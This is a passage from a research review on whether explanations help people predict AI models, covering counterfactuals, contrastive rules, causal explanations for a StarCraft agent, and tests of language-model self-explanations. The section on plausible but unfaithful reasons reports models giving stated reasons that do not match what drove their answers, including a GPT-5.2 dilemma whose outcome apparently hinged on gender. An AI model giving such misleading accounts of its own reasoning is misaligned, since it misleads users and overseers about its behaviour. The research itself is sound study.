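Two other recent experiments with counterfactuals collected people's opinions and didn't ask them to predict anything, so the evidence on new cases comes from the experiments in the table. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) had 167 people rate explanations for qualities such as plausibility and sufficient detail. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) asked 17 people, recruited through personal contacts, whether they preferred counterfactual or causal explanations of a smart environment's behaviour.

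| Experiment and task | Explanation in view while answering? | Group without explanations? | Effect of counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Röber and colleagues: estimate the true price | Yes | Yes | Small benefit, significant for intervals only |
| Röber and colleagues: predict the model | No | Yes | None detected |
| Warren and colleagues: predict the app | No | Yes | 4.6 points better than no explanation |
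| Celar and Byrne: predict the app | No | No | Same as causal explanations |
| Celar and Byrne: make one's own decision | No | No | Better than causal explanations overall |
| Kuhl and colleagues: choose inputs | No, but shown every two rounds | Yes | Large benefit |

The benefit is largest when the new situation differs little from what people have already seen. An Alien Zoo player who has seen a good meal can serve it again, and a house buyer with the model's prediction on the screen already has most of the answer. When people had to predict the output for a case that someone else had chosen, with no explanation in view, only Warren and colleagues measured a benefit, of 4.6 points. Their model had two outputs and five features that everyone understands. Röber and colleagues found no benefit when there were ten features and people had to estimate a price.

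People seem able to benefit from explanations even in an unfamiliar domain, since nobody has experience of feeding shubs. But they have no prior beliefs to rely on there when an explanation teaches them little. This is probably why Celar and Byrne's participants scored 10 points lower on chemicals. Their study had no control group, so it can't show whether the explanations narrowed the gap.

None of these experiments compares people's predictions for test cases inside a range they have read with their predictions for cases outside every such range. That comparison would show most directly whether intervals help, because an interval specifies the model's output only for the cases it covers. It would need wider intervals than Röber and colleagues used, because theirs would cover hardly any test cases. None of the experiments gave one group contrastive rules and another group intervals for the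 same model, either. So far, only reasoning supports the idea that a range helps people predict new cases better than a single point does, and the one experiment that tested it found no difference.

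## Does adding a reason improve prediction?

An interval counterfactual gives the values at which a model's output would change, but not the reason it changes there. Van der Waa and colleagues thought people couldn't predict the insulin system's output because they weren't given that reason. If they were right, people given a rule and the reason for it should predict new cases better than people given only the rule.

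### The comparison that would settle it

In the ideal experiment, everyone would read the same contrastive rules, and only some people would also read a rationale. Since "rationale" has several senses, one group might read how the rules combine and another why each rule holds in the body. Everyone else would read unrelated text of the same length, so that extra reading time couldn't explain a difference between the groups.

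The test cases matter as much as the groups, because the two kinds of rationale should help in different places:

| Added to the rules | One rule applies, rules in view | One rule applies, rules hidden | Two rules conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the rules combine | No gain | Little or no gain | Gain |
| Why each rule holds in the body | No gain | Gain if reasons aid memory | Gain only if the system follows the same logic |

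The first column is a check. Readers who can see the one rule that applies already have the answer, so if adding the rationale improved their predictions, that would suggest it had only made them pay more attention.

None of the experiments most similar to this one adds a reason to a contrastive rule while keeping everything else the same. Some give people reasons without rules, some keep the reasons and vary the contrast, and some have language models make the predictions.

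### Reasons for a game-playing agent's moves

The best evidence that reasons help people predict comes from a study of a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) trained the program by reinforcement learning, so it learned by trial and error which actions bring rewards. It earned rewards by destroying enemy units and buildings. To do that it needed an army, which required barracks and supply depots.

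The researchers drew these dependencies by hand as a graph of causes and effects, with an action attached to each arrow. While the agent trained, regression models learned roughly how much each action changed each quantity. To answer "Why did you build a supply depot?", the method follows the arrows from depots to the rewards and reports the first and last steps. To answer "Why not build barracks?", it does the following:

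1. Trace the chain from the action the agent took (building a depot) to the rewards, using the current state of the game.
2. Trace the chain from the other action (building barracks), and estimate the state in which the agent would have chosen it.
3. Delete whatever the two chains share, following Lipton's Difference Condition, and report what is left along with the goal.

In the paper's example, the agent has one depot and would have built barracks if it had three. The explanation given is that building a depot is more desirable because it leads to more depots, and the agent's goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

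This is almost the opposite of the insulin explanation, which gives a threshold but no purpose. Here the sentence gives the purpose but leaves out the depot counts (one and three), so it's unclear what the agent would do with two depots. Step 3 also removes the army because its size is the same in both chains, even though the army connects depots to the goal. Participants saw the relevant part of the graph next to the sentence, which may have supplied the missing information.

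Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people online and divided them evenly among four groups. One group got these causal explanations, and another got a more detailed version that broke actions into smaller ones. A third was told that an action was likely to increase some relevant quantity, and the last got no explanations. Participants watched five clips of the game and could ask "why" and "why not" questions about each. They then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next.

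A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" earned one and a wrong prediction earned none. The researchers also rescored the answers with no points for "I don't know", and the averages hardly moved, so people must have almost always made a prediction. That makes it possible to convert the scores into approximate accuracy:

| Explanation | Average score (of 16) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
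| Causal | 10.90 | 68% |
| Causal, detailed | 10.20 | 63% |
| Relevant quantity | 8.97 | 56% |
| None | 8.53 | 53% |

The causal group did significantly better than the group without explanations (*p* = .006) and the group that read about relevant quantities (*p* = .034). (The paper's text swaps these two values, but the order in its table fits the differences.) The advantage over no explanation is about 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3 to 27. This is a large benefit for a task that required predicting from memory, and abstention, which complicates the Anchors study, had almost no effect on it.

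The causal group predicted better than these two groups but did not rate its understanding significantly higher. In the insulin experiment, rules had the opposite effect.

Half of the eight clips called for a chain of causes that participants had already seen, with different numbers. The other half showed new behaviour that they could work out only by combining chains from different clips. These clips are close to what the rationale view is about, since they test whether people can combine separate explanations. People did slightly worse on them, but the paper doesn't report a separate comparison of the groups on these clips, so it's unclear how much of the causal group's advantage carried over.

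It is also unclear which part of the causal explanations helped. They added a goal, a causal chain leading to it and answers to "why not" questions, all of which were missing from the statements about relevant quantities. No group read a rule such as "builds barracks once it has three depots", so the study can't show what a reason adds to a rule, or whether the rule alone would have helped as much as the causal explanations.

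The reasons in this study describe how the game works rather than how the agent chooses its actions. They help with prediction because an agent trained to win mostly does what the game rewards. Madumal and colleagues checked this with a simple procedure that predicts the agent's next action from the causal equations. It was right up to 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II, but only about 57% for a simulated walking robot, because the method handles continuous movements badly. People given equally sensible reasons for the robot's movements would probably have learned much less about what it would do next.

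*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a follow-up, comes closer to combining a rule with a reason. Its explanations take the conditions for an action from a decision tree and the reason from a causal chain. They also include the later action that the current one makes possible, because 30 people who wrote their own explanations of an agent mostly referred to what the agent would do next. In a study with 90 participants and three scenarios, these explanations led to better results than two other kinds. But the tree and the later action were both new, so the improvement could have come from either.

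Drawing the graph by hand is a practical obstacle for both methods. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) presents a way to learn the graph from data, though someone still has to specify which quantities make up the environment.

### Reasons aimed at a likely mistake

A reason might help more if it addresses a mistake the reader would otherwise make. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca and colleagues chose foils on this basis. Their participants picked the best of seven exercises for fictional people. For Natalie, a 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible, the AI suggested pilates, while many people would choose resistance training.

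The method predicts that mistake with two models of the same form. Each scores how well an exercise matches a person's fitness, goals and preferences, and multiplies each match by a weight. One model learned its weights from an expert's rankings, and the other from choices laypeople made without help. The foil is the exercise, other than the AI's suggestion, that scores highest under the lay weights.

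In an example with invented numbers, resistance training scores 1 for muscle and 0 for flexibility, while pilates scores 0.5 and 1. If laypeople give muscle a weight of 1 and flexibility only 0.3, resistance training wins 1 to 0.8 and becomes the foil. If the expert gives both a weight of 1, pilates wins 1.5 to 1. The explanation then covers how the two exercises differ under the expert's weights. Resistance training is better for muscle, but pilates is better for flexibility by a larger margin. A language model turns this into sentences and adds background knowledge, such as how pilates lengthens the muscles.

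The analysis included 628 people. They answered five questions without help, then 14 with one of five kinds of support, then five more without help. The table gives people's scores on the last five questions, adjusted for their scores on the first five.

| Support during the 14 practice questions | Unaided score afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Suggestion with reasons for it, no foil | 39% |
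| Contrast with a randomly chosen exercise | 41% |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice, shown after they made it | 43% |
| Contrast with the choice people were likely to make | 47% |

People who saw the predicted foil scored 8 points higher than people who saw only reasons for the AI's suggestion (*p* = .02), a gain of less than half a question out of five. People who saw a random foil scored only 2 points higher than those who saw none, so the benefit may come from addressing the right mistake rather than from contrast itself. But the difference between the predicted and random foils was not quite significant (*p* = .09).

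The comparison between AI support and no support is less reliable than the comparisons among the four kinds of AI support. The researchers dropped people who scored below 20% or kept choosing the same exercise, but only from the groups that had AI support. Leaving such people in the group without support probably widened the gap between that group and the others.

Buçinca and colleagues measured skill at the task by whether people's answers matched the expert's choice. Nobody had to predict what the AI would suggest, which could be quite different. The AI was deliberately wrong in 4 of the 14 practice questions, so someone who always chose correctly would have matched its suggestions only 71% of the time. When it was wrong, people followed it about as often with the predicted foil as without any foil (58% in both groups), so the better explanations don't seem to have taught them when to expect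 an error.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of adding a reason, because everyone with AI support read reasons. The groups differed in whether those reasons came with a foil and which one. The experiment does suggest that a rationale should address what a particular reader is likely to get wrong. An insulin user who thinks coffee raises the dose may benefit more from learning that coffee doesn't affect it than from an explanation of how temperature does. A foil can't address a user's particular mistake when there are only two doses, because the foil is always the other dose.

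### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can write a reason for its own answer without a causal graph or a model of the reader. Researchers test such *self-explanations* by counterfactual simulation, in which a reader uses the explanation to predict the model's answers to other questions. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen and colleagues were the first to apply this test to free-form explanations. For example, if a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader should expect it to say that penguins can fly too.

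Chen and colleagues had a language model write follow-up questions for each explanation. People then inferred the explained model's answer wherever the explanation implied one. For yes-or-no questions, their inferences matched GPT-3.5's answers about 77% of the time and GPT-4's 81% to 84% of the time. These figures don't show how much the explanations helped, because nobody made predictions without them.

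Two 2026 studies by Hong and Roth include that baseline. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 volunteers saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a related yes-or-no question, once before reading an explanation and once after. Some explanations were *chains of thought*, the steps the model wrote out before answering, and others were justifications it wrote afterwards.

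With reasons added, people's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 15 more correct answers out of the 700 predictions in each round, which could easily be chance. The reasons made people much more confident in their predictions, raising their average rating from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

Participants' comments suggest that a reason helps when it contains a criterion that covers the follow-up question. Some participants found such a criterion and applied it as a rule. For instance, one explanation mentioned a programme that provides free or cheaper school lunches to eligible pupils, and a participant used it to predict the answer about who is guaranteed lunch. When the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation hadn't mentioned, participants had to guess.

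Language models gained far more than people from the same kinds of explanation. A stronger model's accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points on average, and a weaker model's by about 31. Part of the weaker model's gain may come from answering more often, since it scored only 40.5% on one set of yes-or-no questions without explanations, which is worse than guessing. A language model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time on the questions both answered. Results from language models are therefore a poor guide to how much people would gain.

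Hong and Roth's second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compares self-explanations with *verbalised feature attributions*. An outside method produces these attributions by changing parts of the input, measuring which parts affect the answer most, and putting the result into a sentence. GPT-5-mini made all the main predictions, and no people took part.

Three smaller language models answered questions about short passages. GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages, across 1,204 pairs. The table shows the gain in the share of predictions that matched exactly, compared with giving no explanation.

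| Explanation | Gain in percentage points (range over three models) |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten in fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word, in a fixed template | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The justification given after the answer is closest to what people usually mean by a reason, but it helped much less than naming a single sentence from the passage. Smoother wording didn't help much either.

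The chain of thought improved prediction, but much of the benefit came from information about the passage rather than about the model being predicted. GPT-5-mini also gained when it used one model's chain of thought to predict a *different* model. The reasoning of Llama, one of the three models, added 24.0 points when predicting Llama and an average of 18.2 when predicting the other two. In one example, the follow-up question is when a certain office was founded, and the chain of thought already includes the fact that the passage doesn't mention that office. This nearly gives away the answer of any model that reads carefully.

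*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found clearer signs that self-explanations contain information about the model. The study tested 18 models on tasks closer to the insulin example, such as judging from a short description whether a patient has heart disease. Five other language models predicted the tested model's answer for a similar case that differed in up to two features. Self-explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, and helped more than explanations by outside models that had given the same answer.

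Because a high starting score leaves little room to improve, Mayne and colleagues also divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An increase in accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, is a third of the possible improvement. Self-explanations produced between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement. No people made predictions, so it is unknown whether they would gain as much.

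### Reasons that sound right and mislead

A stated reason is *faithful* if it accurately represents how the model reached its output, and *plausible* if it makes sense to the reader. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warns that a model's explanations of its own outputs convince people even though it is unclear whether they are faithful. Someone who relies on a plausible but unfaithful reason can confidently make wrong predictions.

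In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork. Anyone who read this would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it gave the opposite answer. The explanation was factually sound but misled people about the model. This doesn't seem unusual, because Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation (about 0.01 to 0.02) between how plausible people found an explanation and how well it predicted the model's other answers. Training a model to give explanations that people like may therefore not help them predict its answers.

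Newer models have the same problem. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a driving dilemma in which going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When they swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The principle implies going straight in both cases, but the choice apparently depended on gender, which the explanation didn't mention. Across ten of the models, between 6% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

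Some of these mismatches may be due to chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so a single contradiction doesn't prove that the stated reason was false. Mayne and colleagues collected only one answer per question. Faithfulness also varies between models and tasks, as *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found, so faithful explanations on one task are weak evidence that a model's explanations will be faithful on another.

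An irrelevant reason can also mislead people. One of Hong and Roth's volunteers first predicted GPT-4's answer correctly, then read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. The volunteer concluded that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous and switched to a wrong prediction.

The same could happen with a rationale for a contrastive rule. Suppose a designer explains the exercise rule by adding that working muscles use up glucose. A user who plans to spend the afternoon moving furniture might reasonably expect a lower dose, but if the system counts only planned exercise, moving furniture won't change its advice. The reason would then make the user confident in a wrong prediction, where the rule alone would have left them unsure.

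A rationale can therefore lower accuracy as well as raise it. Suppose the rules settle 60% of new cases and the reader guesses the other 40%, with a 50% chance of being right each time. If a rationale points to the model's actual output in 75% of the unsettled cases, overall accuracy rises by 0.4 × (0.75 − 0.5), or 10 points. If it does so in only 40% of them, accuracy falls by 4 points.

Designers can find out which of these to expect if the rationale includes a claim about the model's outputs. To check "exercise takes priority over temperature", they can run the system on hot days with long workouts and count how often the claim holds, just as they would measure a rule's precision. They can't check the sentence about muscles and glucose this way because it doesn't describe the model's outputs.

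## What the tests of understanding measure

Anchors generated by the same algorithm made people's predictions nearly perfect in one study but had no reliable effect in another. Such conflicts may come from the tests as much as from the explanations.

Conflicting results are common. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies from about five years. Eleven of the papers it tabulates checked whether explanations or transparent models improved people's performance on tasks such as predicting a model's output. Four found only benefits, three found none, and four found a benefit in some conditions but not in others. Results were more favourable for *felt* understanding, which eight papers found that explanations raised and three did not.

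These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement, because Rong and colleagues grouped results that were not significant with harmful ones. A small study can miss a benefit that a larger one would detect, as the insulin experiment may have done. The choice of task also matters. In one of the studies they cover, by Arora and colleagues, asking people to alter an input revealed differences that did not appear in forward simulation.

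### Changing only how correct the explanation is

Studies that compare explanation methods usually change several things at once, such as the explanations' length, appearance and fidelity. Baer and colleagues changed only how correct the explanations were, which they could do because they simulated the classifier and so knew exactly what determined each output.

Each time series in the study was a jagged random line with an extra peak (Class A) or valley (Class B) added at a random position. The line had other peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the highlighting to find the one that determined the class. A fully correct highlight lay over the added peak or valley. For three of the four groups, the researchers shifted the highlight sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it lay over the added peak or valley.

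The 200 participants predicted the class of 20 series and learned the classifier's answer after each one. They then predicted 20 more without feedback. The highlights stayed on the screen throughout, so participants didn't need to remember an explanation, but they had to work out for themselves what the highlighted shape meant.

| Correctness of the highlights | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Described the right pattern |
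|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with a 95% interval from a 15-point loss to a 2-point gain.

Accuracy did not fall significantly further between 70% and 55%, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a further drop of 10 points or more. They suggest a threshold below which making an explanation worse no longer matters. The task could also have produced this result, because the group at 70% scored only about 4 points above chance, and a further drop of 10 points would have meant scoring below chance. On an easier task, the two groups might have differed.

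Few people shown fully correct highlights scored near the group's 69% average. Of the 51 people in that group, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test series right, which guessing would achieve less than 1% of the time. If the other 28 averaged 50%, those 23 must have averaged about 92%. When the highlights were 70% or 55% correct, nobody scored above 75%. Poorer highlights seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out the pattern, rather than making everyone slightly less accurate.

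It is unclear why so many people failed with fully correct highlights. When asked what pattern the classifier used, 23 people across the four groups described only the highlighting, so they may not have understood that they should look at the line underneath it. But only six of them were in the group with fully correct highlights.

Accurate prediction is also hard to interpret. Of the 23 accurate predictors in that group, 12 described the right pattern, nine described a wrong one and two described none. Some of the nine may have recognised the shape but been unable to describe it. A researcher using only the written question would have concluded that about half of the accurate predictors did not understand the classifier.

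A contrastive rule would have told people what they had to work out from the highlighting: "Class A because the highlighted stretch has a peak; a valley would have made it Class B". Many of the people who scored near chance could probably have applied that rule, so the experiment is not evidence against rules. It also had no group without explanations, so it could not measure how much the highlights helped.

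When a person predicts a model's output wrongly, the explanation may be wrong or the person may have misapplied it. Bin Rawshan and colleagues note that researchers can compare a person's prediction with either the model's output or the output that the explanation implies. Suppose a rule agrees with a model on 90% of cases, and a reader applies it correctly 80% of the time, whether or not the rule matches the model. With two possible outputs, the reader will match the model 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). The same answers match the rule 80% of the time, so most of the shortfall comes from mistakes in applying the rule.

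### When a test is too easy

Many tests leave little room for an explanation to help. Suppose an explanation lets people correct a quarter of the predictions they would otherwise get wrong. If they would score 50% without it, they will score 62.5% with it. But if they would already score 80%, either by intuition or by always predicting an output that the model gives in 80% of cases, they will only reach 85%. The gain is 12.5 points in one test and 5 in the other, although the explanation is equally good. Dividing each gain by the largest gain possible, as Mayne and colleagues did, gives 25% in both tests. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a study needs about a dozen people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the larger gain, and about 63 for the smaller one. A researcher with 20 people per group would probably report that the explanation works in the first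 test but not the second.

Hase and Bansal dealt with this by choosing test items so that knowing the true answer was no help. Even this may not be enough, because people can share a model's mistakes. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* demonstrates the problem with language models in place of people. The classifiers were wrong on half the test items, so always giving the true answer would score 50%. Yet language models that received only a task description and the names of the classes scored above 70% on several datasets. To do that, they must have matched at least 40% of the classifiers' errors:

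0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

If a person and a classifier both take an ironic film review literally, the person would predict the classifier's mistake without having learned anything about the classifier.

Explanations helped the language models most on the dataset with easily confused labels, such as anger and annoyance, where scores without explanations were lower. This fits the arithmetic above, though the explanations for that dataset may also have been more informative. Explicitly telling the language models to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

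Another remedy is to hide what the outputs mean, for example by renaming "surgeon" to "Class 0". This removes the shortcut but can create a new one. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* includes a dummy explanation that only names the hidden class. Although it contains no information about how the classifier decides, it outscored every real method of its kind because it revealed what the labels stood for to the language models. Experiments with people could have the same flaw. If a rule about "Type 1" mushrooms mentioned a poisonous chemical, participants could guess what the label meant and then use what they already knew about mushrooms.

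Baer and colleagues avoided these shortcuts by using data that nobody had any intuition about. But this made the task so hard that more than half the people with perfect explanations scored below 80%, and the task resembles few decisions that people make. Rong and colleagues advise researchers to monitor the difficulty of such tasks and to include a group without explanations, because if an experiment only compares explanations with one another, one of them can score best even if none helps.

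### Predicting a system and deciding with its help

Some researchers object that predicting a model is the wrong test, however well designed, because people consult a system to make decisions. The main evidence is *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by the lead researcher of the exercise study.

Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals, and the question was whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time, and there were two kinds of explanation for its answers. *Example-based* explanations showed four similar meals. *Deductive* explanations listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, such as avocado and bacon. Each person who received explanations saw both kinds, one in each half of the session.

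Rong and colleagues classify the ingredient lists as rule-based explanations, but the lists were not if-then rules. They gave no threshold and no foil, and readers had to know already that avocado is fatty. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about contrastive rules.

In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision. In the other, 65 people saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation and made their own decision, while smaller groups had no explanation or no AI.

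| | Examples | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: share of people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Deciding, AI right: accuracy | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding, AI wrong: accuracy | 63% | 48% |
| Deciding: share of people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |

People's preferences reversed between the two experiments. Those who predicted the AI preferred and trusted the examples, while those who made their own decisions preferred and trusted the ingredient lists. The two kinds of explanation tied on performance in the prediction test, and overall they did not differ significantly in the decision test. A difference appeared only when the AI was wrong. In those cases, people with examples were more likely to reject its advice (*p* = .01), even though people in the decision test preferred the ingredient lists.

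Buçinca and colleagues think the difference arises because people have to study the explanation in a prediction test but can ignore it when making a decision. Ingredient lists took more effort to use, so people making decisions may have skipped them and accepted the AI's advice. The researchers repeated both experiments and report the same main results.

The overall tie in the decision test also depended on how often the AI was wrong, so a researcher could make the examples look better or worse by changing only the AI's accuracy. With a 75% accurate AI, the figures in the table give 74% for examples and 73% for ingredient lists. If the AI had been wrong half the time and people had behaved the same way, the results would have been about 71% and 65%.

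The prediction test had a more serious weakness. To separate knowledge of the AI from knowledge of food, the researchers told participants the true fat content of each meal. Someone who ignored the explanation and gave the true answer should have matched the AI about 75% of the time, but participants averaged 64%. The explanations may have distracted them, or they may not have tried very hard, since they finished all 24 questions and the questionnaires in seven minutes on average. Either way, the test is a poor way to find out which explanation is better, because participants did worse than they would have by ignoring the explanations and giving the true answers.

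Other researchers defend prediction tests. In their *CoAX* study, Bin Rawshan and colleagues call understanding an AI's predictions a prerequisite for working with it effectively. Baer and colleagues are more cautious and call prediction a minimal requirement. They argue that explanations that can't help people predict a model under controlled conditions are unlikely to improve decisions in practice.

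"Necessary" seems too strong. In one of the meals, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. A person who saw four pictures of fries next to the churros could reject the advice without being able to predict what the AI would do with the next meal. The 2020 results do show that prediction scores are a poor basis for choosing between explanations meant to support decisions. These scores are less of a problem when the question is whether people can predict a system, because the test measures that directly. But it measures what people can do when they have to pay attention, and an insulin user in a hurry may not read the rule at all.

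### Feeling that one understands

Asking people whether they understand is easier than testing them, but their answers are often misleading, as they were in the insulin experiment and in Chromik and colleagues' loan study.

In Baer and colleagues' study, people who saw highlights that were 55% correct predicted barely better than chance, yet 37% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Among people who saw fully correct highlights, 59% agreed. Only in that group did ratings of the explanations correlate with prediction accuracy, and the correlations were weak to moderate (0.28 to 0.43 across the five questions).

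The missing correlations at 70% and 55% correctness may be weak evidence about people's self-knowledge. If everyone guessed on 20 questions, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the 70% and 55% groups had standard deviations of 13.1 and 12.5. Only about 20% to 30% of the variation in their scores could have come from real differences between people, and ratings can't correlate with luck. This doesn't explain the result at 85%, where scores varied much more than luck would produce but most of the ratings were still nearly unrelated to them.

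A fairer test of ratings is to give some people explanations with no useful information. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports such a test with 189 people, who had to choose the best ages, as determined by an online calculator, to claim US Social Security payments. In ten practice problems, everyone saw the calculator's answer after making a choice. One group also read informative explanations, and another read explanations that only restated known facts. Everyone then solved ten new problems without explanations.

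People rated the two kinds of explanation as equally satisfying, but those who had read the informative ones made significantly smaller errors afterwards (*p* = .0025). This is encouraging evidence that people can apply an explanation to new cases, because the correct answer was the calculator's output and participants could not look back at the explanations.

The comparison with no explanation is less clear because the result depends on the scoring. The benefit of informative explanations was not significant when measured by the size of people's errors in years (*p* = .073), but it was significant when measured by the bonus they earned (*p* = .036). Both measures scored the same answers and differed only in how they treated large errors. The bonus fell by a quarter for each year of error, so errors of four and eight years both earned nothing.

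Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, compared people's opinions of rules with their performance when using them. They randomly assigned 288 people to six conditions: no AI, an AI without explanations, or the same AI with similar examples, feature contributions, rules (anchors) or counterfactuals. The anchors were shown with their precision and coverage. After practicing on eight loan applications, participants accepted or rejected eight more while seeing any advice and explanation their condition provided.

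Twelve participants described the rules as useful and easy to understand, but another twelve complained that the rules were hard to understand or lacked the "reasoning" behind them, much as participants in the insulin study had. Rules did not significantly improve people's decisions. Counterfactuals came closest to doing so, but people rated them as significantly harder to understand than feature contributions. Cau and Spano conclude that counterfactuals improved accuracy, but the result (*p* = .015) was above the .01 threshold they had set.

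This test, too, may have hidden any benefit. The AI was normally right about 83% of the time, but the researchers chose eight loans, of which it got only five right. Their figures for the individual loans show that people followed its advice 69% of the time when it was right and 77% of the time when it was wrong. They made the correct decision in about 52% of cases, while someone who always followed the AI would have scored 62.5%. With only three wrong recommendations, a single misleading loan could greatly change these figures, and 85% of participants followed one of the three.

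Participants in the loan study didn't have to predict the AI's recommendation because it was always on the screen. Those who found the rules useful may have been right that the rules helped them follow the AI's logic. But an anchor can describe that logic accurately even when the AI is wrong about a loan, so knowing why the AI rejected an applicant doesn't tell people whether the applicant would have repaid.
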